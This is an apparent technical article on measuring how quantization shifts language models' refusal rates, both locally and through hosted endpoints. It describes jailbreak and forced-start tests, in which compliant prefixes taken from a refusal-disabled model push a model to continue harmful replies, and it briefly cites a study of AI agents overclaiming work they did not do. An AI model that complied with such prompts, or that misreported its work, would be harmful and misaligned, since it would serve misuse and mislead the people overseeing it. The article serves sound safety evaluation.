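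Kadadekar examined 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. In every pairing, the two measures rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. But if quality and safety were unrelated and the direction in each of the six models were a coin toss, all six would agree only 2 times in 64, so about 35 of the 36 pairings would be split by chance. The result fits the conclusion that quality is a poor guide to safety, but it doesn't show that the relationship truly reverses from one model to another.

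A study with four arms could answer both questions for AWQ. It would run the original model and the AWQ-rounded weights in both Ollama and Transformers. For the AWQ arm in Ollama, the tester would convert the weights back to 16-bit numbers, which keeps the rounding errors, and save them as a GGUF file. If refusals fell in both programs after AWQ rounding, the weights would be the cause. If they fell only in Transformers, the tester would next check the routines for 4-bit weights. If the original model also refused less in Transformers than in Ollama, the tester would check the template and the default settings.

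## A study that separates rounding error from other changes

Kaya ran a controlled experiment of this kind on three small chat models and also varied the rounding error, comparing 4-bit builds with 16-bit copies that contained fake rounding errors of the same size. A 4-bit copy differs slightly from its original in nearly every weight, and the weights could be changed by the same amount in countless other ways. If most of those changes make a model comply more often, its refusals are fragile, but if only the real rounding error does, the problem is specific to that build.

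The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful reply that someone had started for it, while Llama-3.2-3B became less likely to comply with jailbreak prompts. On average, the fake errors had neither effect.

### The controls

| Element | What Kaya did |
|---|---|
| Source weights | Made every build of a model from one bf16 checkpoint, and published the start of its SHA-256 |
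| Engine | Used mlx-lm 0.32.2 for all builds except the GGUF ones |
| llama.cpp builds | Converted them at a fixed commit, sent the prompts as token IDs, checked the token count, and compared each build with its own bf16 version |
| Chat template | Fixed the date that Llama's template inserts |
| Decoding | Greedy, at most 128 new tokens |
| Hardware | One Apple M2 Pro, with one model in memory at a time |
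| Repeatability | Regenerated 100 replies for each of two models, all identical token for token |
| Judge | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at 4 bits, for every arm |

Kaya also wrote down each main test before collecting the data for it, which prevents a researcher from trying several analyses and reporting only the most striking one. Kaya recorded the plan as dated commits in a private repository, so outsiders have to ask for the history to check the dates.

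The study includes many comparisons, so a few would look significant by chance. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest *p* in a group of tests by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. For example, Llama's 8-bit GGUF build complied 2.8 points less often than its baseline, with a *p* of 0.027. It was one of four GGUF comparisons, so the corrected *p* is 0.11 and the result no longer counts as significant.

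Two tests matter most here. In the forced-start test, the model receives one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, then continues that reply. Those tokens come from a copy of the same model with its refusals disabled. In the free-start test, the model writes the whole reply to one of 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to keep the model from refusing.

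### The 8-bit null build and churn

To interpret a changed label, a tester needs to know how many labels a harmless change would alter. Rerunning the original model with greedy decoding altered none in this setup, but zero changes is too strict a standard for a copy with different weights. Kaya used an 8-bit build as the null build because its rounding errors hardly change the likelihood the model assigns to ordinary text.

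In the forced-start test, the 8-bit builds gave different text for most prompts, and 3% to 10% of the labels changed, or about 17 to 56 labels in a set of 562 prompts. About as many labels changed from harmful to harmless as the reverse, so the rate of harmful replies stayed about the same. A single request that the original refuses and the 4-bit copy answers is therefore not evidence that the copy is less safe overall.

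Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, explain why a score can stay level even when many answers change. They call these changes flips, and found that flips are most common when a model's top two answers have nearly equal probabilities. On MMLU, a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of the original's correct answers but 13.2% of its wrong ones, because the original was usually less certain of its wrong answers. Refusals probably behave similarly, with responses to borderline prompts flipping in both directions.

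At 4 bits, the churn was 18.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, 18.5% for Llama and 8.0% for Qwen3-4B, roughly double the 8-bit figures. This churn matters less in practice because most people run chat models with random sampling, which also makes results vary. When Kaya sampled at a temperature of 0.7, two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and the original and the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4%. With sampling, the 4-bit Llama under a forced start therefore behaved much like another run of the original. Qwen2.5-3B's labels, however, became less stable from run to run.

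Another way to set the standard is to leave the weights alone and change something else. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, did this with two decision models, which choose one option from a fixed list instead of writing text. The table shows how many of 2,400 decisions changed:

| Change | 9-billion-weight model | 27-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
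| Restart llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart vLLM, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 20 | 22 |
| Switch from Transformers to llama.cpp, 16-bit | 6 | 16 |
| Raise the batch size from 1 to 8, 16-bit | 8 | 15 |
| Use another kernel for one type of layer, 16-bit | 10 | 14 |
| Quantize to 8 bits (Q8_0), same engine | 21 | 25 |
| Quantize to 4 bits (Q4_K_M), same engine | 139 | 84 |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits had a far larger effect than any change that left the weights unaltered, while the effect of rounding to 8 bits was close to that of restarting a 4-bit vLLM server. Blagojevich and Sunderland had predicted that changing the engine would alter more decisions than 8-bit rounding, but 8-bit rounding altered more. The order could be different for chat models, which write many tokens per reply.

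An 8-bit build may change refusals too much to serve as a null build. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that rounds the activations as well as the weights. It raised SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate on 520 harmful requests by 9.2 percentage points. Shuffling the order of the requests, which changed the batches, altered 35 labels at 8 bits and one at 16 bits. In a related test with multiple-choice questions, this sensitivity disappeared when the activations stayed at 16 bits. A tester should therefore check that the null build's refusal rate is stable before using its churn as a yardstick, and keep the batches the same in both arms.

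### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya found a clear shift in two of the three models. The figures in this table use the judge's labels, and the counts for Qwen2.5-3B are calculated from the published rates:

| | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 562 | 400 |
| Original's compliance | 18.0% | 45.0% |
| 4-bit build's compliance | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| Shift, with 95% interval | +6.2 points (+2.8 to +9.8) | −10.3 points (−14.0 to −6.2) |
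| Only the original complied | 33 prompts | 54 prompts |
| Only the 4-bit build complied | 68 prompts | 13 prompts |

Chance alone would be unlikely to produce either split. For Llama's split of 54 to 13, the exact McNemar test gives a *p* below one in a million.

Kaya first noticed the Llama shift in a development set of 200 jailbreak prompts, where it was −14.5 points. Picking the most striking result from several models tends to exaggerate the effect, so Kaya tested it again on 400 prompts that hadn't been used to pick it. The shift shrank somewhat but remained large. Qwen3-4B's shift of 10.0 points towards compliance in the development set replicated less well.

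Quantization seems to have made Llama more likely to refuse requests written in the style of a jailbreak, whether or not they are harmful, rather than better at recognizing harm. On harmless requests in that style, the 4-bit build refused 5.7 points more often than the original (*p* = 0.017, without correction for multiple tests). Its refusals of ordinary safe requests hardly changed.

General damage to the model doesn't explain the shifts either. Kaya measured damage as the drop in the log-likelihood that each build gives to the original model's harmless replies, in nats per token. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B lost 0.144 nats, which raises perplexity by about 15%. Llama lost only 0.038 nats, the least of the three models at 4 bits, but had the largest free-start shift. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, reduced the likelihood more than the default format did for every model, yet it left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start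 rate almost unchanged.

### The gap between judge and human labels

Kaya also labelled part of the forced-start data by hand. The results were very different for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Shift in harmful replies, in points | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main judge | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Llama Guard | +11.0 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Human labels | +19.4 | +0.7 | −4.0 |

Llama Guard is a model trained to classify harmful text. All three sources indicate that Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant, but the human estimate is three times the judge's.

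The size of the estimate from human labels is very uncertain because of how Kaya chose which replies to label. For each model, Kaya labelled every pair in which the judge had called only one reply harmful, 25 pairs in which it had called both harmful, and 25 in which it had called neither harmful. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge called neither reply harmful on 393 prompts, so each of the 25 labelled pairs from that group counts for about 16 prompts. If only the 4-bit reply in one of those pairs seemed harmful to Kaya, that pair would add 2.8 points to the estimated shift.

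Some of the 19.4 points must come from pairs that the judge rated the same. The judge rated the two responses differently on 101 of the 562 prompts. Even if the human labels had marked all 101 as shifts towards compliance, those prompts would account for only 18.0 points.

Abbas and colleagues offer a way to understand the gap. If a judge has the same error rates in both arms, the measured shift is the true shift multiplied by the difference between the share of harmful replies it catches and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. A judge that caught 40% and wrongly flagged 8% would turn a true shift of 19.4 points into 0.32 × 19.4 = 6.2. These rates are invented to match the result, but Kaya's judge did miss harm recorded in the human labels. A judge with the same error rates in both arms can only shrink a shift, but one whose rates differ between the arms can also reverse it or create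 a false one, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example.

Abbas and colleagues found a gap in the other direction. Across eight models, the refusal rate measured by a keyword detector fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits, while they estimated, using human labels for calibration, that harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. They assume that replies with the same automatic labels are equally likely to be harmful at either precision. They suggest checking this by labelling both replies wherever the outcome changed, which Kaya did for all the split pairs.

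Before labelling, Kaya set a minimum kappa of 0.60 for agreement between the judge and the human. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two raters agree on 85% of replies and would agree on 70% by chance, kappa is (85 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 0.5. Agreement fell below the threshold for two of the three models. Kaya had planned to label another 100 pairs in that case, chosen from those where the judge had found no difference, but didn't do so. Those labels would have helped most with the wide interval.

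Truncation caused part of the disagreement. Most replies reached the 128-token cap, and the judge and the human annotator differed on how to label a reply that was cut off partway through complying. Kaya was also the only human annotator. The labelling page hid which build had produced each reply, but it showed the two replies side by side, which may have made differences between them stand out. A second annotator who saw one reply at a time would be a good check on Kaya's labels.

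### Fake rounding errors of the same size

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared quantization with artificial noise in an earlier paper, *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* They added noise with the same total size as the rounding error to several models and measured how well the models predicted the last word of a passage. The models performed best when the largest values received the most noise, and almost stopped working when the smallest values did. A fair control must therefore match how the error is distributed across the model as well as its total size.

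Kaya did this matrix by matrix. Let *W* be an original weight and *E* its rounding error, so that the 4-bit build restores it as *W* + *E*. In the first section's example, *W* is 0.12 and *E* is −0.02. The controls would change that weight as follows, with invented random values:

| Build | Construction | Weight becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit | *W* + *E* | 0.10 |
| Dense copy | *W* + *E*, stored at 16 bits | 0.10 |
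| Mirror | *W* − *E* | 0.14 |
| Shuffled | *W* plus the error of another weight in its group of 64, say +0.01 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian | *W* plus random noise, scaled to match the errors in its row of the matrix, say −0.007 | 0.113 |
| Half | *W* + ½*E* | 0.11 |
| Double | *W* + 2*E* | 0.08 |

All the controls are 16-bit models and run with the same kernels as the original. Kaya made three shuffled and three Gaussian builds for each of the two models with a clear shift, and repeated the test that had shown it. The shifts, in points with 95% intervals, were:

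| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit | +6.2 (+2.8 to +9.8) | −10.3 (−14.0 to −6.2) |
| Dense copy | +4.8 (+1.2 to +8.4) | −10.7 (−14.8 to −7.0) |
| Mirror | −3.0 (−6.0 to 0.0) | +3.7 (−0.2 to +7.8) |
| Three shuffled builds | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three Gaussian builds | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random builds | +0.4 (−2.1 to +2.8) | −1.1 (−4.0 to +1.8) |
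| Half | +2.7 (−0.5 to +5.9) | −5.8 (−9.2 to −2.2) |
| Double | +10.7 (+6.4 to +14.9) | −17.8 (−22.5 to −12.8) |

The dense copy has the rounded weights but doesn't use the 4-bit kernels. Its likelihood was almost identical to the real build's, and its first token matched on at least 99.5% of prompts, which rules out the kernels as the main cause. Kaya had planned to run this check on only 150 prompts per model. On those prompts, the dense Qwen2.5-3B shifted by 0.7 points and the real build by 4.7, so Kaya reran the check on all 562. Extending a test after a disappointing result can bias it, but Kaya also reports the first result, and 150 prompts were too few to tell the two builds apart.

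The random builds test whether any disturbance of this size would move the model in the same direction. Their average shift was close to zero in both models. The real builds differed from that average by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 9.1 for Llama, with both intervals far from zero.

The mirror tests for a subtler kind of general damage, where disturbing these particular weights causes the same shift whichever way they move. In that case, the mirror would shift the model in the same direction as the real build, but both mirrors shifted it the other way. Neither mirror's shift is significant alone. The part of the shift that reverses with the error, calculated as half the difference between the real and mirror builds, is +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B (+2.8 to +6.4) and −7.0 for Llama (−9.1 to −4.9). For Llama, another 3.3 points didn't reverse, so up to a third of its shift may come from something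 more general.

In the scaled builds, the effect grows steadily with the error, which would be unlikely if the real build had shifted by accident. The half-size Llama build is the most useful for testers because its compliance rate fell by 5.8 points (*p* = 0.002) even though it lost only 0.005 nats per token. That loss raises perplexity by about 0.5%, too little for most quality checks to detect.

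Kaya calls both shifts "rounding-specific". The evidence is strong that their direction depends on the pattern of the error, but weaker that real rounding errors are more dangerous than random ones. If the real error were a seventh random draw, it would have a one-in-seven chance of causing the largest shift. It did so in both models, but Kaya had picked these two cases because the real build had shifted. The Llama builds also varied widely, and the three shuffled ones averaged almost half the real shift. Rounding might therefore be one draw from a wide range of possible errors, some of which happen to change refusals a lot.

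The variation also shows why one random control isn't enough. A tester who had made only the first shuffled Llama build would have measured −7.3 points and concluded that any disturbance makes the model refuse more. The first Gaussian build, at +6.5, would have suggested the opposite. Khan, L and Misri (2026) had the same problem in *Bits or permutations?*, which measured how strongly a small model prefers one answer position in multiple-choice questions. On their scale, 4-bit rounding raised the preference from 0.15 to 0.53, while two draws of equally large Gaussian noise gave 0.15 and 0.37. They left open whether rounding does more than noise.

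Noise can also predict churn poorly. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats quantization as random noise added to the gap between two options' scores, so the smaller an option's lead, the more likely it is to lose it. Its formula gives a decision about a 16% chance of flipping when the lead is as large as the typical noise, and about 2% when the lead is twice as large. The formula worked reasonably well for models trained to score replies. For Qwen2.5-3B acting as a judge with 4-bit rounding, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, including many that the original model had made by a wide margin.

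Kaya also looked for the cause inside the models by measuring how far each build's internal state moved along the refusal direction. In both models, the real error moved the state in the expected direction and the mirror moved it in the opposite one. But the state moved nearly as far in several other Qwen2.5-3B builds that didn't comply more often, so this measurement couldn't replace testing the replies.

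### Other 4-bit formats and the null result for Q4_K_M

If the pattern of the error matters, other 4-bit methods should give other results, since they round the same weights differently. Kaya tested three on the same prompts:

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| MLX default | +6.2 (+2.8 to +9.8) | −10.3 (−14.0 to −6.2) |
| AWQ | +4.8 (+1.4 to +8.2) | +1.0 (−3.0 to +4.8) |
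| GPTQ | Failed build, excluded | −5.2 (−9.2 to −1.2) |
| llama.cpp Q4_K_M | −1.2 (−4.4 to +2.1) | +2.5 (−0.8 to +6.0) |

AWQ reproduced one of the two shifts, and Q4_K_M reproduced neither. Q4_K_M ran in a different engine, but this is unlikely to have hidden a shift, because it was compared with a baseline in the same engine and the two engines didn't differ significantly at bf16.

Q4_K_M uses more memory than the MLX default, at 5.00 bits per weight compared with 4.50. For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya could rule out the extra memory as the explanation, because an MLX build with smaller groups also used 5.00 bits and still shifted by 4.1 points. Kaya makes no such comparison for Llama, so the extra half bit could be part of the reason there.

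The null result also doesn't show that Q4_K_M left refusals unchanged. Q4_K_M changed 15.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's labels and 11.5% of Llama's, and the intervals include net shifts of several percentage points. To claim that a build is as safe as its original, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first sets a margin, the largest shift that would be acceptable in either direction. The build passes if the whole 90% interval for the shift lies within that margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

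The tester has to justify the margin and choose it before seeing the data. Abbas and colleagues used equivalence tests for calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They chose a margin of 0.02, which is well above the average difference of 0.0035 between two runs of the same configuration and well below the largest loss they had measured, 0.154. Of 80 changes, 48 passed with this margin and 68 passed with a margin of 0.03.

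Suppose a tester allows compliance to shift by up to 5 points. Q4_K_M would pass for Qwen2.5-3B, because even its 95% interval stays within 5 points of zero. It would fail for Llama, where the 90% interval reaches about +5.4. With a margin of 3 points, it would fail for both. Churn makes a narrow margin hard to meet even if the net shift is zero. With 400 prompts and 11.5% churn, the 90% interval extends about 2.8 points to either side of the estimate, so a build could pass a 3-point margin only if the measured shift were almost zero. With 1,600 prompts, the interval would extend 1.4 points to either side.

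These results may not hold for other models or builds. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights from two developers, using greedy decoding and short replies, and the two clear shifts came from different sets of prompts. The Q4_K_M files were made without an importance matrix, but many popular GGUF files are made with one. An importance matrix changes the rounding error, so even a Q4_K_M file of the same Llama model would need its own test if it was made with one.

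## Hosted models whose weights cannot be inspected

Kaya could control the weights, engine and template because the models ran on Kaya's own computer. Many open models are too large for that, and developers of closed models don't publish the weights. In both cases, testers choose a model by name, send prompts to its endpoint (a company's online address for that model) and get text back. The provider chooses the weight file, precision, engine, chat template and hardware, and can change any of these without notice.

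Most providers say little about these choices. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models and found that only two disclosed optimizations that could alter the replies. Willison points out that even knowing a hosted model's quantization may not be enough to predict its performance.

### What a tester can record

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
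|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot name, such as deepseek-v4-flash-0731 | Which version the provider claims to serve | Whether the precision, engine or template has changed |
| System fingerprint, a code that some providers return with each reply | A new value indicates a change in the provider's setup | Whether the provider updates the code after every change |
| All request parameters | What the tester asked for | Whether the server applied them |
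| Provider and route of each call | Which company answered | What that company ran |
| Time of each call | Whether a shift coincides with a known update | The cause of the shift |
| Reported number of prompt tokens | A mismatch reveals a different template or tokenizer | Whether two prompts of equal length are identical |

A dated model name is still much better than an undated one, because Evertz and colleagues found that attacks on two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded at very different rates. Pape and colleagues advise repeating important tests of hosted models and describing the results as time-dependent. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends also recording the context limit, retries and whether each reply was complete.

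The token count that a provider reports can help show which prompt template it uses. Gao and colleagues compared providers' counts with those from their own copies of the templates. For Llama 3.1, the older Llama 3 template matched the providers' counts, but the standard template, which inserts the current date, did not, so they used the older one for their reference copy. By October 2024, the provider Together had switched to the template with the date, which changed its prompts under the same model name.

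### Model equality testing

Gao and colleagues also developed a way to test whether an endpoint's replies could have come from a given set of weights. It is a two-sample test, meaning that it compares two sets of data and asks whether both came from the same source. In their main simulations, it worked as follows:

1. Choose 25 prompts. They used fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
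2. Collect about 10 replies per prompt from the endpoint and 10 from a reference copy, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 50 tokens.
3. Measure how similar two replies to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Average this similarity within the reference replies (*R*), within the endpoint's replies (*E*) and between the two sets (*B*). The distance is *R* + *E* − 2*B*, a version of a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
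5. Draw both sets from the reference copy 1,000 times and compute the distance each time. The *p*-value is the share of these distances that are at least as large as the one for the endpoint.

In an invented example, the reference answers one prompt with "the red car" and "the red bus", and the endpoint answers it with "the blue car" and "the blue van". The two replies from each source match in two positions, so *R* and *E* are both 2. The four possible pairs across the sources match in 2, 1, 1 and 1 positions, so their average, *B*, is 1.25 and the distance is 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5.

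A tester who can't draw thousands of extra reference replies can get a *p*-value by shuffling the replies between the two sets. These four replies can be split into two pairs in three ways, with distances of 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The real split has the largest distance, but *p* is still 1/3, so two replies per source are too few to show a difference.

The table gives the share of simulated tests that told a quantized copy from the original 32-bit model, at a 5% significance level:

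| Model | 4-bit copy (NF4) | 8-bit copy (int8) | Original against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test usually detected 4-bit copies, but for Gemma-2 it did little better than chance. It also lost power when it compared characters instead of tokens, which is often necessary because many endpoints return only text. For Llama 3 8B, detection of the 4-bit copy fell to 38%. Raising the number of replies per prompt from 10 to 50 brought it back to 100%. Gao and colleagues estimate that an audit of that size would cost less than $5.

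They then audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. These results are two years old and do not show what the same companies serve today.

A failed test doesn't show what caused the failure. In simulations, changing only the temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 made the test fail at least 97% of the time. An endpoint can also fail without performing worse. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B failed, but it solved 68% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 67% for the 32-bit weights.

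Passing is weak evidence when the test has little power. With the stricter rules of the audit, it would have detected an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B only 12% of the time. Together had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all its endpoints passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, as the paper discloses.)

### Quantized and partial substitutions

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well such audits work against a provider that tries to hide a cheaper model. They trained text classifiers to tell 8-bit copies of four models from the originals. The classifiers were between 48.7% and 51.7% accurate, no better than guessing, although the same kind of classifier had earlier told different models apart about 98% of the time. Models asked about their own size or quantization answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

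Model equality testing did better on large models, but a provider can defeat it by sending only some requests to the cheaper copy. When 20% of the replies came from an 8-bit copy, the test detected the substitution about as often as it raised false alarms.

If a share *ε* of the replies comes from the substitute, the average reply moves only a fraction *ε* of the way from the original's average to the substitute's. The MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks to *ε*² of its full value, which is 4% when *ε* is 0.2. The tester would then need roughly 25 times as many replies to detect the substitution as well as a complete one.

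A provider could also recognize well-known benchmark questions and answer only those with the genuine model. The study contains no evidence that any company does this, but the possibility is a good reason to write new prompts for an audit.

Even with greedy decoding, an endpoint's text can be expected to differ from a local copy's because engines and batching change the arithmetic, so a mismatch isn't evidence of substitution. Cai and colleagues made this comparison with 100 prompts on Llama 3 8B and Gemma-2 9B, and no reply from the providers matched the local one exactly.

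Token probabilities are more sensitive than generated text to small changes in a model's weights, but they also vary between inference engines and GPUs. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed didn't return token probabilities.

Later methods try to learn more from each call. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that compares only one reply per prompt from the endpoint with about 100 from a local copy. An audit would be harder for a provider to spot because no prompt has to be repeated. The test requires access to the local model's probabilities, so it can't be used on closed models.

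*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) aims to detect a different model while ignoring harmless changes in settings. Its method flagged complete substitutions 78% of the time and small temperature changes 8% of the time. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model used a different level of reasoning effort, so a flag needs further investigation.

The closest equivalent to a checksum for a hosted model is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can attest which code and weights it has loaded. The tester would then trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider. Cai and colleagues found that using such an environment reduced total throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. The main obstacle is that providers have to offer the service and publish hashes to check against.

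### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Developers of open models have their own reason to check other companies' endpoints. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to the models. After it released K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, users reported benchmark scores that didn't match the company's. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these mismatches came from wrong decoding settings. But the company also found a large gap between its own endpoint and a third-party one on another benchmark, and after testing various providers it called such differences widespread.

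Its first tool, the K2 Vendor Verifier, focuses on tool calls. According to *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, in the documentation for the testing toolkit EvalScope, the tool sends a fixed set of conversations to an endpoint. It then compares the tool calls, and the stated reason why each reply ended, with those from Moonshot's own endpoint.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results for K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025. Moonshot's standard endpoint made 1,958 tool calls, its faster Turbo endpoint made 1,984, and Fireworks made 1,703, which is 13% fewer than the standard endpoint. Every call was in a valid format, so a check of the format alone would have missed this difference. Like the rejected requests in Tang and Zheng's tests, missing tool calls could be mistaken for refusals.

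The broader Kimi Vendor Verifier came out with the K2.6 model and has six parts:

| Check | Purpose | Moonshot's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | Confirm that the endpoint enforces the required settings | Must pass |
| OCRBench | Quick test of reading text in images | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision | Find faults in image processing | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Find cache faults and quantization damage in long replies | 98.4 |
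| Tool calls | Compare when the model calls a tool and whether the format is valid | Used as the baseline |
| SWE-Bench | Test longer programming work | Not in the public version |

The full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. None of the six checks measures refusals, so an endpoint could pass them all and still have a system prompt that changes how it handles harmful requests. The baseline is also Moonshot's own commercial service, which outsiders can't inspect.

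Under the parameter check described in EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, a compliant endpoint must reject any non-default value for settings such as temperature. Moonshot requires a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode, so safety testers can't use greedy decoding. They have to collect several replies per prompt and compare refusal rates instead of single labels.

A hosted model can differ from the official endpoint through no fault of the provider. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes using the verifier to investigate Kimi K2's tool calls in vLLM, and recommends copies of the model whose chat templates are newer than two specific commits. A provider that had downloaded an earlier copy could have served the correct weights with a template that worked badly in vLLM.

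### Routing services

Routing services such as OpenRouter offer many models through one interface and forward each request to one of several providers. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) tested OpenRouter on a common social science task, classifying sentences from British party manifestos. They conclude that using an open-weight model at a temperature of zero isn't enough to make such work reproducible when a router chooses the provider, though researchers often hear that it is.

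Suppose one provider's copy of a model refuses 80% of harmful prompts and another's refuses 60%. If a router sends 70% of requests to the first provider on Monday, the measured refusal rate is 74%. If it sends only 40% there on Tuesday, the rate falls to 68%, and the model seems less safe even though neither provider changed anything.

Testers can prevent this by fixing the provider. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a study of whether AI agents claim to have done more work than they did, used OpenRouter for two open-weight models. It kept the same provider throughout each run, switched off fallbacks (automatic transfers to another provider) in every request, and reported results separately for each provider. Even with these controls, a provider could still change what it runs.

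### Comparing two endpoints

A tester who can only query two endpoints can report how the two services behaved over a certain period, such as "From 5 to 9 October, with these settings, endpoint A refused 74% of the prompts and endpoint B refused 68%." That is useful to someone choosing between them, but it doesn't show that quantization caused the difference, even if B advertises 4-bit weights.

Three additions to the design make the comparison more informative.

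**Interleaved calls.** The tester sends each prompt to both endpoints within a short time, in random order. Suppose one company runs both endpoints, and on Wednesday it updates its system prompt, which lowers refusals on each from 80% to 70%. A tester who ran endpoint A on Monday and endpoint B on Friday would find a false 10-point difference. If the tester had interleaved the calls evenly over the week, both would score about 75%. If the company updates only one endpoint, interleaving can't cancel the effect, but the tester can use the dates of the replies to estimate roughly when it began.

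**Repeated reference prompts.** The tester sends a small fixed set of prompts at the start of the comparison, at intervals and at the end, collecting several replies each time. Model equality testing can then compare an endpoint's replies with its earlier ones. The set should include borderline harmful requests, because a new safety filter might change the replies to those but leave Wikipedia continuations unchanged. Ordinary prompts are also useful. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on code and detected the change in its Wikipedia continuations more than half the time, even after only 42 training steps.

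For an open-weight model, the tester can host a reference copy by running the published 16-bit weights in a pinned engine, then send it the same prompts as the endpoint. Running a 4-bit copy in the same engine shows whether the equality test can detect 4-bit rounding in this model. If it can, and the endpoint's replies match the 16-bit copy's, the endpoint probably isn't serving similar 4-bit weights for all its traffic. If the endpoint still refuses more often than the 16-bit copy, a hidden system prompt or filter is a more likely explanation than quantization.

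If a model is too large for the tester to host, the tester can only compare providers with one another, as Gao and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 405B. This comparison can reveal an outlier, but not which provider is closest to the published weights. A closed model may have only one provider, in which case the tester can check only whether the endpoint has changed since an earlier date.

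## A complete record for one comparison

A tester who runs a downloaded model locally can keep constant the files, software and settings that a hosted service hides. The example below compares a fictional chat model, Example-3B-Instruct, at bf16 and 4-bit precision. The hashes and scores are also invented.

The tester writes down the plan first. Both versions will answer the same 500 harmful requests with greedy decoding, and a two-sided exact McNemar test will compare their refusals at a threshold of 0.05. If about 10% of the labels change, 500 requests give a 95% interval of roughly 2.8 points on either side of the measured change in refusal rate. The test will then usually detect a 4-point drop but probably miss a 1-point drop.

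### The order of the checks

The cheap checks come first, because a mistake in the files or prompts makes every later run worthless.

| Step | What it rules out | What the tester may conclude if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Resolve the revision and hash the files | An updated or damaged original | Nothing about this release until a fresh download matches |
| 2. Build the quantized copies from those files | A copy made from other weights | The tested file refuses more or less often, for unknown reasons |
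| 3. Fix the engine, container and decoding settings | A difference in software or settings | One package refuses more often than the other |
| 4. Compare the token IDs in every arm | A different chat template or tokenizer | Nothing about the weights until the prompts match |
| 5. Run the same-engine baseline twice | Random variation between runs | Rates averaged over several runs may differ, but a single flip means little |
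| 6. Run the original in Transformers | A conversion or engine fault that affects every GGUF file | The shift holds for this engine, which may itself be faulty |
| 7. Run the null build | The ordinary effect of a tiny change to the weights | Something in the quantized files or their kernels changes refusals, but not necessarily 4-bit rounding |
| 8. Run the 4-bit copy and the paired test | Chance | The test found no shift, which doesn't show that the two are equally safe |

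The same-engine baseline in step 5 is the bf16 model, converted to GGUF and run in llama.cpp like the 4-bit copy. If it didn't fit on the tester's GPU, the only baseline left would be the Transformers run in step 6, perhaps on a bigger machine, and the comparison would be between two packages.

### The record

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Original | example-lab/Example-3B-Instruct, commit 7c1e04b9… |
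| Original weight files | SHA-256 a93f5d10… and b20c77e4… |
| bf16 GGUF file | SHA-256 51d8ee02… |
| 8-bit null build | Q8_0, SHA-256 c7740b1f… |
| 4-bit copy | Q4_K_M, no importance matrix, SHA-256 08ba96d3… |
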